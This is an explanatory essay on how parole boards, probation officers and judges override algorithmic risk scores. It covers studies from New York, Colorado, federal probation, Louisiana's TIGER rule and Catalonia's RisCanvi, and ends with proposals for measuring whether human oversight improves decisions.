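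Statistical scores don't depend on a psychologist's impressions, but their inputs can also be biased. Wang objects that risk tools rely on data that reflect years of racial bias in the criminal justice system. Suppose two men each have four arrests for drug possession, but police make one arrest for every five offenses in the first man's neighborhood and one for every ten in the second's. The four arrests then stand for 20 offenses by the first man and 40 by the second, yet both men get the same points. If police watch Black neighborhoods more closely, a Black man may have committed fewer offenses than a white man with the same score, and a board that treats them alike is being harder on the Black man.

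Laqueur and Copus point out that if inflated arrest records are a weaker sign of risk for Black prisoners than for white prisoners, a model that leaves out race will overestimate Black prisoners' risk, while a model that includes race can correct for this. New York's board can't legally consider race, so they ran their predictions both with and without it.

How serious the problem is depends on the crime. Laqueur and Copus cite evidence that police enforce drug possession laws unequally. They also cite studies comparing arrests with victim surveys, which suggest that the racial gap in arrests for violent crime reflects a real difference in offending rather than in who gets caught. Partly for that reason, they predicted violent felony arrests separately. The objection applies more strongly to tools that count all arrests equally, and to tools like Colorado's that count parole violations as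 reoffending.

Controlling for disciplinary records can hide part of a racial gap in parole decisions. If guards write up Black prisoners more readily for the same behavior, a researcher who controls for write-ups will miss the effect of that bias. Similarly, controlling for the type of lawyer leaves out any part of the gap that comes from differences in who can afford to hire a lawyer.

### Do members depart from the score more often for one group?

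The direct way to find out would be to compare the share of each racial group that the board refused among prisoners whom a guideline favored for release. None of the official breakdowns on Wang's list makes this comparison. Godfrey, Tan and Zapryanova point out that there is little quantitative research on parole, and that even less is known about race.

Weak, indirect evidence suggests that some boards may deny parole despite a favorable risk score more often when the prisoner is Black. In Massachusetts, Black applicants had risk levels at least as favorable as white applicants' but got parole slightly less often. The state's figures don't show whom the board refused at each risk level, and the difference could come from the crime or the type of institution. In California, about half of the racial gap remained after Young and Pearlman took account of professional assessments. Commissioners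 may have refused more Black candidates despite good evaluations, or they may have been more willing to overlook bad evaluations of white candidates. These two explanations would call for different remedies.

Comparing departures toward denial by race requires dividing them by the number of applicants the guideline favored for release. Suppose a guideline favors release for 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, and the board denies parole to half of the favored applicants in each group. The board has departed from the guideline for 30 white applicants and 20 Black applicants, but it treated the two groups the same, with a departure rate of 50% for both.

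Even then, counting departures from the guideline can miss bias that affects the advice itself. If Colorado's members rated Black prisoners' parole plans as weaker for no good reason, the guideline would advise refusing parole to more of them, and members who followed that advice would not be recorded as departing from it.

Equal departure rates are not always fair either. Godfrey and colleagues note that boards may be able to correct biases from earlier stages of the justice system or make them worse. A member who thinks police records exaggerate a Black prisoner's risk may release him against the guideline's advice. If many members do this, the board will release Black prisoners against the advice more often than others, which could be favoritism or a sensible correction. To tell which, researchers would have to find out how often the people released against the advice went on to commit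 crimes.

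## Do departures from the score predict reoffending better than the score?

The best argument for departing from a risk score comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared human judgment with statistical prediction in the 1950s. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a man will go to the movies every Friday, but one Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula that day, because it doesn't account for injuries. Researchers now call any decisive fact that a formula leaves out a "broken leg."

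A parole board can learn facts that a risk score leaves out. Two officers may have heard a low-risk prisoner say which witness he plans to attack after his release. Colorado's risk scale, for example, has no item for such a threat.

The argument works only if members save their departures for facts this strong. Suppose 150 of 1,000 low-risk prisoners will reoffend. Twenty of the 1,000 have made serious threats, and 16 of those 20 will reoffend. A member who refuses only those 20 is right four times in five. But if the member also refuses 200 others because of weaker doubts, and 40 of them will reoffend (20%, slightly above average), only 56 of the 220 refusals (25%) are correct. The score's estimate of 15% was too low for these 220 people. But if the member treats them all as high-risk, and high-risk people usually reoffend 60% of the time, the member's forecast is much less accurate. So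 a member can correctly identify people who are riskier than their scores suggest and still make the predictions worse.

### Board members' own forecasts

In 1977 and 1978, the five members of Pennsylvania's board filled in a questionnaire right after each of 1,035 parole interviews. They rated the prisoner's risk of committing another crime and prospects under supervision, among other things. Carroll, Wiener and colleagues then followed 838 released prisoners for a year (*Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Prediction in Parole Decision Making*, 1982). The members' predictions were "virtually unrelated" to how the parolees did, and a statistical formula was more accurate.

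The members usually had a theory of why the person had committed the crime, and they predicted a worse future when they blamed drugs, alcohol or the prisoner's character than when they blamed money or circumstances. This was partly sensible, because drug and alcohol problems do predict failure on parole. Their ratings also depended on how credible the prisoner seemed in the interview, which the file didn't predict well. So the interviews probably gave members information that the file lacked, which the broken-leg argument depends on, but that information didn't make their forecasts accurate.

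The board put one of its own theories into draft guidelines in 1979. It separated "criminal addicts", whose drug use was part of a life of crime, from "addict criminals", who committed crimes to pay for drugs, and treated only the first type as a reason to refuse parole. The board dropped the distinction from the final guidelines, partly because it added little to what was already in the file, since criminal addicts had long records that counted against them.

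The study has some weaknesses as a test of members' judgment. Members rated prisoners after the interview, so someone who had decided to refuse a prisoner for misconduct may have added a pessimistic forecast to fit that decision. Carroll and colleagues could follow only the people the board released, and members had refused many of those they rated worst. The results therefore show that members couldn't tell the better risks from the worse ones among people they were willing to release, though they might still have recognized a few very dangerous people.

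*Sex Offenders Emerging from Long-Term Imprisonment* (Hood, Shute and colleagues, 2002), a British study, followed 162 men for four years after release and 94 for six. Every high-risk man reconvicted within four years had been identified as high-risk by at least one board member, as had all but one of those reconvicted within six.

But according to a US Justice Department summary of the study, members also wrongly identified 92% of the men without a new conviction as high-risk. If that's right, they flagged almost everyone, so including the men who reoffended shows little skill at prediction. The 92% may instead be the share of flagged men who had no new conviction, which would mean that members wrongly flagged 11 or 12 men for each one they flagged correctly. Either way, a member's "high-risk" label was a poor reason to think that a particular man would reoffend.

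Counting a man as flagged if any one member was worried also makes the members look better at catching reoffenders than they were individually. If three members each flagged half of the men at random, seven men in eight would have at least one flag.

Hood and colleagues also tried the Static-99 and concluded that it would not have improved on the board. Their study therefore doesn't show that scores predict reoffending better than members do, but it does show that members overestimated the danger, which is a reason to doubt refusals based only on a member's fear.

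### What New York could have done

The largest study of a board's accuracy compares New York's decisions with a risk model that Laqueur and Copus built from the board's releases between 2012 and 2015. The model used 91 facts, such as age, sentence and arrest history, but nothing from the interview. Laqueur and Copus ranked all applicants by predicted risk and asked what would have happened if the board had released those with the lowest risk first.

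Because of selective labels, they did the calculation twice, once with the model's predictions and once assuming that the refused men were twice as risky. Here are their estimates for 2015:

| | Actual | If the predictions are right | If refused men were twice as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest within three years, releasing the same number | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| New violent felony arrest, releasing the same number | 6% | 2% | 3% |
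| Highest release rate without raising either arrest rate | 20% | 80% | 49% |

Doubling the risk is a cautious assumption. Men who were refused parole and left when their sentences ran out had typically had their last hearing only about nine months earlier. If their true risk of a violent felony arrest at that hearing had been double the prediction, it would have had to fall from 18% to the observed 11.7% in those nine months. Laqueur and Copus think this is implausible, especially because the men were 38 on average, an age at which risk no longer falls quickly.

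The 80% figure is plausible because the board's choices had little to do with risk. Of the men the board released between 2012 and 2015, 31% were arrested again within three years. The model predicts that the rate would have been 35% if the board had released everyone, and about 31% if it had held back only the riskiest fifth.

Releasing more people at the same arrest rate still means more arrests, because the arrest rate is the share of released people who are arrested. If a board releases 200 of 1,000 applicants and 33% have a new arrest, that is 66 people. If it releases 800 at the same rate, 264 people have a new arrest. Many of the extra 198 would have been released later and arrested then anyway, but the public would face some additional crime sooner. Holding the number of releases constant gives a cleaner test of accuracy. In that comparison, the model would have cut the number of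 people with a new arrest from 66 to 20, or to 34 on the cautious assumption.

A board may care more about preventing the worst crimes than about preventing arrests in general, so Laqueur and Copus also looked at murder. Police arrested 21 of the 4,168 released men for murder. If the board had released the same number of men but chosen those with the lowest predicted risk of violence, there would have been 14 such arrests. This comparison uses only men whose outcomes are known, so it doesn't require guesses about the others. The numbers are small, but there is no sign that the board was better at preventing murder than at preventing other crimes.

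New York's commissioners may not have been trying to predict reoffending, so these results don't prove that they predict it badly. About 1% of men released after a second-degree murder conviction were later arrested for a violent offense, compared with almost 12% of those released after third-degree burglary. A board that wanted only to prevent violence would have been more lenient toward the first group and stricter with the second. Laqueur and Copus think the board was at least partly punishing the crime, which New York law allows, or protecting itself from political blame. They also compared the board with their own model, which might predict better than the COMPAS scores that commissioners see.

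### Overrides by other corrections staff

Probation officers in the US federal system also depart from risk scores. Their departures are easier to check because everyone they score is already out of prison, so researchers can see what happens to all of them. When someone starts supervision in the community, an officer scores them on 15 items, and the total determines how closely officers should watch them. The officer can override the result with a supervisor's approval.

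*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covers 259,571 people whom officers assessed between 2012 and 2017. Officers overrode the score in 10.6% of cases, and about 99% of those overrides moved the person to a higher risk level. Among people with overrides, the original levels predicted new arrests within two years better than the officers' levels did (AUC 0.67 versus 0.56).

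Much of that drop came from sex offense cases. Policy allowed officers to move anyone with a sex offense conviction to a higher level, and they put 93% of the people whose ratings they overrode for this reason in the highest one. When nearly everyone has the same rating, it can't separate people who are more likely to reoffend from those who are less likely, and the AUC for this group fell from 0.66 to 0.51.

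The other large group, of 13,228 people, consists of overrides that officers made at their own discretion. These are closer to what a board member does when departing from a score. The table shows the share of people at each level who had a new arrest within two years:

| Level | By the original score | After the officer's override |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.4% | 9.7% |
| Low to moderate | 20.6% | 7.6% |
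| Moderate | 29.3% | 18.1% |
| High | 18.8% (of only 32 people) | 21.7% |

After the overrides, almost everyone in the second level had started out as low-risk. Officers had judged these people more dangerous than their scores indicated, but their arrest rate was 7.6%, about the same as the rate for low-risk people as a whole.

The officers' reasons help explain this. They cited substance abuse most often, in about a quarter of the discretionary overrides. More than half of their reasons concerned things the score already measured, so they weren't true broken legs. Cohen and colleagues call this double-counting.

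One objection is that the officers may have been right about the danger, and closer supervision then prevented the arrests. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overridden group's overall arrest rate is 15.0% whether they sort people by the original risk level or the new one. But sorting the same people differently can't change the total, so this doesn't show whether supervision worked. An earlier federal study that they cite is better evidence. It found that people with overrides reoffended at about the same rate as others with the same original risk level. For the officers to have been right, supervision would have had to cancel out almost exactly the extra danger they had noticed.

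Most overrides in these studies were stricter than the score, but a Canadian study by Guay and Parent (2018), summarized by Cohen and colleagues, suggests that caution isn't the only reason for their poor accuracy. Staff overrode the score for 237 of 3,646 people on probation or released from custody, and lowered the risk level in 144 of those cases. The AUC for the people with overrides still fell. In a 2015 study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, overrides reduced accuracy, but by too little to rule out chance.

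Cohen and colleagues recommend using overrides sparingly rather than abolishing them, because officers who can't override a score may manipulate the items to get the result they want. The developers of risk tools suggest overriding at most 10% of assessments, and perhaps no more than 2% to 3%. That limit doesn't strictly apply to Colorado's guideline, which is only partly a forecast, but it's hard to believe that three in ten prisoners there have unusual circumstances that justify departing from it.

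### Closer supervision is not better prediction

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a study of parole officers in Georgia, seems to contradict this. It analyzed 8,352 people released on discretionary parole between 2013 and 2015. (Powell works for the state agency that supervises them.) A risk score from 1 to 10 recommended one of three levels of supervision, and officers could choose a stricter or more lenient one. The researchers looked only at people whose recommendation would have changed if their score had been one point higher or lower.

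Officers chose a stricter level than the score indicated for 1,254 people, and 55% of them were arrested again within three years, compared with 62% of those for whom officers followed the score. With controls for differences between the people, the gap was 5 to 8 percentage points. Rearrest rates did not change significantly when officers chose a more lenient level.

Even if stricter supervision caused the whole drop, that wouldn't show that officers predict better than the score. Suppose 100 people each have a 60% risk of a new arrest, and close supervision lowers anyone's risk by 6 percentage points. If an officer picks 50 of them at random for close supervision, about 27 of those 50 will be arrested instead of 30. The officer's overrides have reduced reoffending, even though the officer made no prediction about who would reoffend. To show that officers had spotted risk the score missed,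 researchers would need to know how many of the people officers chose would have reoffended without the extra supervision.

In both this study and the federal one, people whom officers moved to a higher risk level had fewer arrests than others at the level they were moved to or from. Cohen and colleagues took this as a sign that the officers had predicted badly, while Assamidanov and Powell took it as a sign that supervision had worked. We can't tell from arrest rates after the override which explanation is right.

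It also isn't certain that supervision caused the drop. Assamidanov and Powell say the agency assigned officers to parolees at random, but the officers then chose whose scores to override, and not at random. Assamidanov and Powell think officers picked people who were more likely to reoffend, which would make the true benefit even larger. But the people who got stricter supervision were slightly older than those for whom officers followed the score, and had fewer past arrests for property crimes (1.9 on average against 2.2) and drug crimes (1.3 against 1.9), though more for violence. Some of them may have been less likely to be arrested again for any crime.

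The result for lenient overrides is more favorable to the officers. If closer supervision cuts reoffending, looser supervision should increase it, unless officers chose people who could do without it. They may have done so, but the results would also make sense if the level of supervision made little difference and officers happened to be strict with lower-risk people.

Refusing parole prevents crime outside prison for as long as the refusal lasts, whomever the board refuses. Even a board that refused people by lottery would prevent some crimes, so preventing crimes is not evidence that a board chose the right people to refuse.

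### Evidence in favor of discretion

The men whom New York's board refused parole turned out somewhat riskier than the model predicted, so members may have known something that was not in the file. But any benefit from this knowledge was small compared with what the board lost by refusing so many men whom the model rated as safe.

The economist Ilyana Kuziemko (2013) made a stronger case for boards, also using data from Georgia. She concluded that time in prison reduced reoffending there and that the parole board held riskier prisoners longer, so that prison space went to those whose imprisonment prevented the most crime. Mechoulan and Sahuguet's national figures on time served are consistent with her conclusions.

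Kuziemko also found that prisoners respond to the chance of earning release. After Georgia abolished parole for people convicted of certain crimes, those prisoners broke more rules, completed fewer programs and reoffended more than prisoners unaffected by the change. This benefit depends on prisoners believing that good conduct will help them get out, not on how well the board predicts reoffending. A board that keeps refusing people because of their original crimes gives them less reason to believe it.

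She compares a parole board with fixed sentences. The comparison shows that having a board can be better than having none, but a board that sorts people by risk can still do worse than if it had followed a score. A score could also provide much of the incentive, as long as it gave enough credit for conduct and programs. A scale based only on fixed factors, such as past convictions, would give prisoners no reason to change.

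The value of extra prison time may also differ between states. Among the New York men whose sentences ran out, Laqueur and Copus found that each additional year between the last hearing and release was associated with a 5% higher overall arrest rate and no difference in violent arrests. The comparison wasn't randomized, but if longer imprisonment made these men safer, one would expect their arrest rate to fall with each additional year.

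### How a board could test its own broken legs

Because of selective labels, departures toward release are much easier to check than departures toward denial. Colorado's board, for example, released 95 very high-risk people against the guideline's advice. If members had noticed good signs that the guideline missed, these 95 should reoffend less than people at the same risk level who were released when the law required it. If, say, 60% of the 95 reoffended, compared with 78% of the others, a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance, even with so few people.

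The board couldn't check whether a prisoner it refused would reoffend until the sentence ended, and the prisoner might have changed by then. It could still ask members to write down, before the vote, which fact justified departing from the score and whether the score already included it. After a few years, it could compare how well each kind of fact predicted reoffending. If prisoners who had made specific threats reoffended more than their scores predicted, and prisoners whom members described as "lacking insight" did not, members would know that specific threats were the better reason to depart from the score.

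## What do one-sided overrides show about human oversight of algorithms?

Governments that use algorithms to advise on serious decisions usually promise that a person will have the final say and can correct the algorithm's mistakes. Parole boards have worked this way for decades. When their members override the advice, they usually do so to deny parole to someone the score or guideline favored.

Some of this imbalance is arithmetic, since a board that releases fewer people than its guideline favors must depart from it more often toward denial than toward release. Members may be stricter than the guideline because the law gives them reasons to refuse that the score doesn't cover, because they know things the score leaves out, or because they fear releasing someone who reoffends more than holding someone who would not.

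### Extra reasons, extra information or extra caution?

In New York, a prisoner must be a good risk, and release must not make the crime look trivial. The second condition can only add denials. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants are low-risk, and the board thinks that 180 of them haven't served enough time. It will deny those 180 despite their scores. It won't release any of the other 400, because serving enough time doesn't make up for being dangerous. All its overrides will be denials, and none will be a mistake about risk.

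This explanation works less well where the decision-maker's job isn't to punish. Federal probation officers only choose how closely to supervise someone, yet about 99% of their overrides raised the risk level. Some of that imbalance arises because they couldn't lower the level for people already at the bottom. The explanation also doesn't fit Colorado's board well. Most of the board's departures were toward release in the year to June 2020 and toward denial three years later, and its legal grounds for refusal are unlikely to have grown that much.

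Information that a risk score leaves out can be good or bad, so it should lead board members to depart from release guidelines in both directions. Suppose a guideline favors release below a 30% risk of reoffending, and that 100 prisoners have a 25% risk and another 100 have a 35% risk. A member then learns something about each prisoner that lowers the risk by ten percentage points for half of each group and raises it by ten for the other half. If the member applies the same 30% cutoff, they will refuse 50 people from the first group and release 50 from the second.

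Overrides would be one-sided if board members heard mostly unfavorable information about prisoners, which may happen because prisons record the fights a man got into but not those he walked away from. But in that case, people refused parole against the algorithm's advice should be clearly riskier than their scores suggested. In New York they seem to have been only somewhat riskier, and the people whom federal officers moved up from the lowest risk level were hardly riskier at all.

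The third explanation needs no private information. Say that a member thinks releasing someone who reoffends is nine times as bad as refusing someone who wouldn't have. If the prisoner's risk is *p*, releasing him has an expected cost of 9 × *p*, and refusing him has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 10%, so the member will release only people below that risk:

| Risk of reoffending | Expected cost of release | Expected cost of refusal | Member's decision | Guideline with a 30% cutoff |
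|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.95 | Release | Release |
| 15% | 1.35 | 0.85 | Refuse | Release |
| 25% | 2.25 | 0.75 | Refuse | Release |
| 35% | 3.15 | 0.65 | Refuse | Refuse |

Suppose a guideline recommends release when the risk of reoffending is below 30%, but a board member releases only people below 10%. All of the member's overrides will be refusals. If 400 of 1,000 applicants fall between the two cutoffs and their average risk is 20%, the member will refuse about 80 people who would have reoffended and 320 who wouldn't. The member may accept all of the guideline's risk estimates and disagree only about values. A 30% cutoff treats releasing someone who reoffends as about 2.3 times as bad as refusing someone who wouldn't, while a 10% cutoff treats it as 9 times as bad.

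A ratio of nine to one could be a sincere moral view, especially if the feared crime is murder and refusal means one more year in prison. It could also come from how people find out about mistakes. When a parolee commits a crime, there is a victim, a news story and a record of who voted for release, but nobody learns of the mistake when a board refuses someone who would not have reoffended. A member who would accept the guideline's ratio as a private citizen may therefore act on a much harsher one at work.

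Colorado's reversal fits this explanation best, since keeping people in crowded prisons carried an obvious cost during the pandemic.

But caution about risk doesn't explain whom boards refuse. A member with a 10% cutoff would release the safest people first, but Colorado's board released people at low, medium and high risk at nearly the same rate. A third of the men New York released in 2015 were arrested again within three years, so its commissioners weren't successfully limiting release to very safe people either. Most likely, fear of blame makes boards release fewer people, and they choose which ones based largely on the crime, readiness and the hearing.

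### The case against relying on human oversight

Parole boards aren't the only officials who override risk tools in one direction. Green (2022) reports in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that pretrial judges in several US jurisdictions often detain defendants whom a risk tool recommends releasing. He collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that a person must have discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", but none of the seven defines that word precisely.

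Green argues that policies requiring human oversight assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that research contradicts this. People often defer to automated advice even when it is wrong (automation bias), and training reduces this but doesn't eliminate it. When people do override an algorithm, they tend to choose the wrong cases. Explaining how the algorithm works doesn't reliably help, and in some experiments it made people trust bad advice more.

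He thinks the task itself is partly to blame. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its errors, which is harder than making a prediction.

Green's second objection is that oversight policies make bad algorithms acceptable. An agency can answer any complaint about a tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and if something goes wrong, it can blame that person. His example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as the scores didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that scores can only improve sentences by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any.

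Much of this applies to parole, but in Colorado and New York the more common problem for prisoners is that their risk score supports release and the board denies it. A rule that guarantees a human decision doesn't protect them from this. Policymakers mostly imagine a person protecting people from a harsh or unreliable algorithm.

Much of Green's evidence is about how well people predict, so it applies less directly to a New York commissioner who denies parole to a low-risk man because of his crime. That commissioner is judging something the score doesn't measure.

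Green doesn't want algorithms to decide alone. Before an agency adopts a tool, he wants it to show in writing that the tool suits the decision and that people can actually oversee it. The evidence would come from experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the tool. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, and the agency would then track overrides. He thinks that when a decision requires a lot of discretion, as parole does, people should make it mainly or entirely themselves, and that even a trustworthy algorithm should have a role only if research shows it improves their decisions.

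### A tool that judges ignored

Oversight can also fail because the overseer never looks at the risk scores. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in Pennsylvania about a risk tool the state introduced for sentencing in July 2020. Only two said they consulted it regularly, and neither could remember a case where it had made a difference. The state sentencing commission's analysis also found no effect.

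The tool gives each defendant 0 to 18 points for factors such as age and past convictions. After years of public hearings and more than 100 mostly hostile submissions, the commission removed the features that people objected to most, and the final version didn't show judges the score. If the tool rated a defendant low-risk or high-risk, a small box on a form read "Additional Information", suggesting that the judge order a background report. Otherwise it read "NA".

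Most of the judges had already decided when to order such reports, and nearly half didn't find them helpful. Several asked Pruss to show them where the box was. One phoned a supervising judge during the interview because they didn't believe the county had such a tool. About half complained that risk tools ignore a defendant's humanity, but a small majority supported using them at some stage of a criminal case. Pruss therefore blames how the state designed and introduced the tool more than a general distrust of algorithms.

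The sample is small, and only 17% of the judges she approached took part. But judges who agree to be interviewed about a risk tool are probably more interested in it than most, so those who didn't take part may have paid the tool even less attention.

These were sentencing judges, and a parole board that sees a full score on every file is in a different position. Still, the study is a warning about how to read departure rates. A member who never looks at the score will agree with it in many cases and disagree in others, and the log will look like the work of someone who considered the advice each time. (Colorado's members do at least see the advice, since they have to explain each departure.)

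### What discretion can put right

Defenders of discretion reply that every score has errors and blind spots that only a person can notice, and there is evidence for this. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and Pruss cites a study finding that their decisions reduced the gap the algorithm would have created between Black and white children. In Virginia, judges often didn't follow a sentencing tool that would have lengthened young people's sentences.

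The power to override algorithms has also made outcomes worse. Virginia's judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. In Kentucky, judges ignored lenient recommendations for Black defendants more often than for similar white defendants. As a result, a tool meant to reduce pretrial detention widened the racial gap and didn't increase releases overall.

A parole case from Louisiana shows discretion working well. Alonzo Allen was serving 40 years for drug and gun offenses and had a moderate risk score, partly because boards had revoked his parole twice. At his hearing in 2021, the warden praised his work on his addiction and said he had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. A board member asked whether the score might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was sober, was driving a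 truck and had not violated his parole, according to an investigation by the news organizations ProPublica and Verite News.

Allen's case is the kind that defenders of discretion have in mind, because the board heard relevant evidence that wasn't in the score. But it is one success chosen by reporters, so it doesn't prove that members can pick the right exceptions. The defenders' argument supports discretion only if members are willing and able to override scores in both directions.

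### Advice in Colorado, a barrier in Louisiana

The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Administrative release and revocation guidelines* makes the guideline's recommendations to the board "advisory." Members can depart from them in either direction as long as they give a reason, so the law itself doesn't favor refusal. Any imbalance comes from the members, the matrix and the rest of the parole system.

Louisiana's law favors refusal. According to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024), from August 1, 2024, a prisoner seeking parole must have gone three years without a major disciplinary offense, completed certain programs, and received a low-risk rating from an approved tool. Even then, every member of the panel must vote for release, according to the Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*. The rating requirement wasn't wholly new, since Justia's *2017 Louisiana Laws* (2017), a compilation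 of statutes, shows it as a condition on one route to parole. But seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to rule out large parts of its prison population automatically.

The law lets board members override the risk score to deny parole but no longer to grant it, so human oversight now works only against the prisoner. Any one member can vote no if the tool wrongly rates a dangerous person low-risk, but nobody on the board can correct the mistake if it wrongly rates a safe person moderate. Under this law, Allen would not get a hearing today.

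Louisiana's prison department built the tool, TIGER, with researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) to work out which prisoners needed classes, treatment or counseling. Most of its items, such as age at first arrest, work history and past parole revocations, describe things a prisoner can't change. Before the new law, a score could also help people get out of prison. LSU credits a low-risk score with helping Theortric Givens leave Angola prison after 44 years.

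About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have moderate or high ratings, though not all of them would otherwise be eligible for parole. In the law's first four and a half months, the board canceled at least 70 hearings because of scores. One was for Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair and was serving 20 years on drug charges. Past parole violations weigh heavily in the score, and he had violated parole decades earlier by drinking and staying out after curfew. His blindness and use of a wheelchair seem like facts a board member should be able to weigh against a score.

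The law's author, Senator Patrick McMath, said it would let the board concentrate on the most deserving applicants instead of a backlog of unrealistic ones. The board's annual reports show no sign of a growing backlog, since the number of cases it heard fell by 40% between 2016 and 2023. A better defense is that legislators are entitled to decide how much risk the public should bear, and that a fixed rule treats everyone with the same score alike. That would justify a strict cutoff, but it wouldn't explain why members can be trusted to refuse a low-risk prisoner but not to release a moderate-risk one.

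Louisiana's figures also roughly show how much the low-risk rule guided the members' own votes. Verite News reports that the board paroled 858 people in 1,785 hearings in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024, and 185 people in 714 hearings in his first two years. The grant rate fell from 48% to 26%. If members had mainly been looking for low-risk people, the rate should have risen once the law excluded everyone else.

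About three-quarters of the drop in paroles came from people who never had a hearing, since 714 hearings would have produced about 343 paroles at the old grant rate. The law didn't cover the first seven months of the period, though, and other things changed too. Landry has appointed five of the seven board members, and the two strictest of the five voted for release in only about 21% of cases. The board's director says earlier reforms had already released many people with easier cases.

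Denials on this scale eventually show up in a budget rather than in a news story about a particular decision. Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026), in *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*, cite a forecast by the Crime and Justice Institute, a research organization, that the state's rollback of parole will double its prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion for new prisons. That forecast includes the effects of ending parole for new crimes, so it doesn't isolate the cost of the score rule.

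### An override that doesn't last

Prison staff in Catalonia can override a risk score in the prisoner's favor, but prosecutors may still use the original score against him. Since 2009 the region's prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi, which combines 43 items into a low, medium or high rating. Staff take the rating into account in their evaluations, which judges consider when they decide on parole. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) cite a report in the newspaper *Público* of several cases in which staff had lowered a high score and explained why, but prosecutors quoted the original score to oppose release. Singh and Castillo consider this a misuse of the tool, but don't say how often it happens or whether the prosecutors won.

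This practice gives the first number more weight than its accuracy justifies. Singh and Castillo tested the tool on 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% went back to prison within five years for a new crime. It failed to flag 84% of those people and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. By those rates, about 55% of the people it flagged went back, so a high score did indicate higher risk but was wrong almost half the time. About 27% of the people it didn't flag also went back, only slightly below the overall rate.

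Showing the original score makes an override toward release riskier for the judge who accepts it. If the person released commits a crime, the record will include a high score that the judge could have followed. A board could avoid this by showing decision-makers only the final rating and the reasons for it, while keeping the original score for researchers who want to check whether staff were right to change it.

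Singh and Castillo propose building some leniency into the score. They trained 78 models that were about equally accurate and found that all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. For the rest, they suggest using whichever model gives the lowest risk, following the legal principle that doubt should favor the defendant. This would be more lenient than their other new models but stricter than the tool now in use. Among people released in 2019, it would have correctly flagged about 375 who went back to prison, compared with about 85 for the current tool, and wrongly flagged about 370, compared with 70.

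### What European law will require

Singh and Castillo note that the European Union's AI Act classes tools that predict reoffending as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output in any case. An agency that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

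These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes predicting reoffending, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

Under Louisiana's law, nobody on the parole board can reverse a moderate rating, and a tool that left its users so little choice would be hard to reconcile with Article 14. Colorado's arrangement would probably satisfy the article's rule on overrides easily. Colorado's members refuse nearly half of the people the guideline favors, but the Act's oversight rule would be met whether or not those refusals were wise, because it requires that people be able to override a system but not that their overrides improve decisions. To require that improvement,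 the Act would need something like Green's demand for evidence.

### How could a board show that its oversight works?

A board would first have to report departures in each direction separately, each as a share of the cases where it was possible. Colorado's figures allow this, but a single rate of agreement doesn't. The count should include cases where members switched the guideline off or the law canceled the hearing, since a board could otherwise improve its record by keeping difficult cases out of the count.

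Members could also record a provisional vote before they see the score, then a final one. Green mentions this as a way to improve decisions, because people who have to think first rely less blindly on advice. Comparing the two votes would also show whether the score changes decisions. If a member's votes differ in only one case out of 100, the member either already agreed with the score in nearly every case or is ignoring it, and the rate of agreement between the provisional votes and the score would show which.

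The form could help separate the three explanations for refusals by making members choose whether a refusal rested on punishment or another legal ground, on a specific fact missing from the score, or on a view that the predicted risk was too high to accept. Members may not answer honestly, particularly about fear of blame. A board could check by comparing grant rates for prisoners with similar files just before and just after a parolee commits a notorious crime. The crime doesn't change the law or reveal anything about the other prisoners, so a sudden drop in grants would show that members had become more cautious, whatever reasons they wrote down.

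The board would then have to track both kinds of mistake. It can easily count crimes by people it released against the advice, but it can only estimate needless refusals, based on people who leave prison when their sentences end. It should therefore publish that estimate as a range. Even a rough figure would give needless refusals some of the attention that parolees' crimes already get.

Publishing such figures would also make the board's values explicit. In the example with the 10% cutoff, the member kept four people in prison needlessly for each one who would have reoffended. A legislature might think that reasonable for murder and absurd for shoplifting, but it can't judge the tradeoff until someone reports it.
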